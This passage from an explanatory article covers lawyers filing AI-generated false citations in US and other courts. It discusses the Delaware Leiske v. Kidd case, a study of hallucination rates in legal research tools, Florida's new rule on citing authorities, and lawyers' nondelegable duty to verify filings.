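If each of the three shares were one half, there would be eight faulty filings for every entry, but nobody knows the real shares. A case may settle before anyone checks the citations, or a judge may ignore a bad citation without writing about it. The count can also rise without any increase in faulty filings if lawyers and judges get better at spotting them. The list is crowd-sourced and therefore not definitive, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Countries whose decisions are easy to find online are probably overrepresented.

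Some entries may not involve AI. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name a tool. Most of the others list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". An invented case is strong evidence that someone used a chatbot, but a misquoted or misread real case is weaker evidence, because lawyers made those errors long before chatbots existed.

Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain the error, and 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction.

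### When the correction removes only the quotation marks

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and false statements of law. Richard Rollo, who had signed the brief, admitted the next day that he had used an AI tool to revise it and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version.

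Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, objected that Rollo's correction deleted the quotation marks around the invented words but kept the claims about what the courts had decided. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real Delaware decision, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

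The correction arguably made the error harder to find, because it turned the quotation into a paraphrase. A reader can search *Perconti* for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it is missing, but has to know what the decision says to find the error in a paraphrase.

Rollo insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* also describes the cited cases as real. Will's order also mentions non-existent citations, so some of the cases may not be real, but *Perconti* is.

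In November the court fined Rollo $2,500. Brinsa reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not verify the authorities himself before filing. His clients still won the fee dispute.

Other lawyers have made similar corrections. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a lawyer deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill AI, and the penalties and fees came to $110,204, the largest sum for a US lawyer in Charlotin's list. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed several notices of correction, but the defendant still asked for sanctions, partly because the notices had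 not dealt with all the errors.

False quotations can also come from people who start with real cases. A lawyer in Kentucky told the court that he had found relevant cases and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. Charlotin lists three fabricated and two misrepresented authorities in the filing. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had the full text of the decisions or relied on memory. In another Delaware filing, the Court of Chancery (2025) found the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" credited to a real case about an arrest warrant. The judge could not find the sentence in any case, in Delaware or elsewhere.

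### Do tools made for lawyers solve the problem?

Legal research companies sell AI tools that search the companies' case databases before answering, which should prevent most invented cases. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a follow-up to *Large Legal Fictions*, which tested models without search. The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers also tested GPT-4 without search for comparison.

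They wrote just over 200 questions and graded the answers by hand. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular place or date, some asked for simple facts about a case, and some had a false premise. The researchers made two judgements about each answer:

1. **Is it correct?** An answer fails if it contains a false statement.
2. **Do the sources support it?** An answer with an unsupported citation is "misgrounded".

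An answer counted as a hallucination if it failed either test. The second test matters because lawyers need to cite authority, so a correct statement of law with the wrong case attached could still lead to a false citation in court. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, Westlaw's tool in 33%, and GPT-4 in 43%. Although the first two hallucinated at about the same rate, Lexis+ AI gave complete and accurate answers to 65% of the questions, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

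Search did not prevent errors of interpretation. Lexis+ AI gave an abortion-law test from a real Supreme Court decision that the Court had since overruled, and Ask Practical Law AI answered the question about Ginsburg's dissent without correcting its false premise.

The rates do not measure how often the tools fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the questions to be difficult. Thomson Reuters raised this objection and said its own tests found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. LexisNexis, which had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, said this promise covers the links, not the answers. A link to a real case would not have exposed the error about *Perconti*.

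The companies have updated their tools since these 2024 tests, so current rates may be lower. But errors from such tools still reach the courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris* alongside Magesh's results to show that tools with search still hallucinate. In that case, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill AI, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal company. Of the 117 US entries that name the tool a lawyer used, roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These entries can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with these products.

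### What courts require

US courts could already punish Schwartz and LoDuca under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who presents a filing to a court certifies under this rule, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Castel reasoned that an invented opinion is not existing law. The rule also covers lawyers who keep defending a claim after learning that it is baseless, so a lawyer's response to a warning matters a great deal.

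Some courts have added their own rules. By early 2026, several local courts in Florida required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate, but the requirements varied by court. In *In re Amendments* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court replaced these local requirements with a single statewide rule. Since 15 June 2026, signing a filing has counted as a statement that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", even for people without a lawyer. After giving the signer a chance to explain, a judge can respond to a violation with a reprimand, an order to pay costs or dismissal of the case.

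The rule does not mention AI, and the Florida Supreme Court barred lower courts from requiring separate AI disclosures. This seems sensible, because an invented case does the same harm whether a person or a model invented it, and a lawyer who discloses using AI may still not have checked the citations. A commentator in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "surreal" that a court had to put such an obvious duty in writing.

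Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. The signer vouches for a filing's legal grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new sentence about authorities has no such qualification. An honest mistake could therefore violate it, although judges do not have to impose a penalty.

It is less clear whether the new sentence would cover Rollo's correction. A quotation that is not in the case is surely not "accurately cited", but a real case with the right name, volume and page might count as accurately cited even if it does not support the point. A judge could still rely on the older requirement that a filing have good legal grounds.

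The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill AI. In a February 2026 decision, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In June, another federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where it came from.

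### Who has to check

Whoever signs a filing has a duty to check it. LoDuca had trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and Rollo first blamed a paralegal's review, but neither excuse worked. Will called the duty "nondelegable", meaning that a lawyer can ask someone else to check but remains responsible for the result.

If several lawyers sign a filing, each of them is responsible for it. In a patent case with invented and misrepresented authorities, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February 2026 that all five lawyers who signed the filings had broken Rule 11, though it released one of them from further sanctions. Courts consider each lawyer's role when they set a penalty. In Delaware's federal court, a judge found three lawyers in violation but fined only two of them $3,000, as Law360 reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.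 The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

Law firms normally share the responsibility. In *Mata* the firm was jointly liable for the penalty. Rollo's firm avoided a penalty because it had a written AI policy, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa notes that this training protected the firm but didn't prevent the errors in the brief. The exception gives firms a reason to train their staff, but it also spares them a penalty when a senior lawyer ignores the training.

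Judges have to check their own citations too. According to Charlotin, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in November 2025 in which a judge had used two false quotations from case law, apparently produced by AI. A false authority in a ruling may do more damage than one in a brief, because other courts may cite the ruling as precedent.
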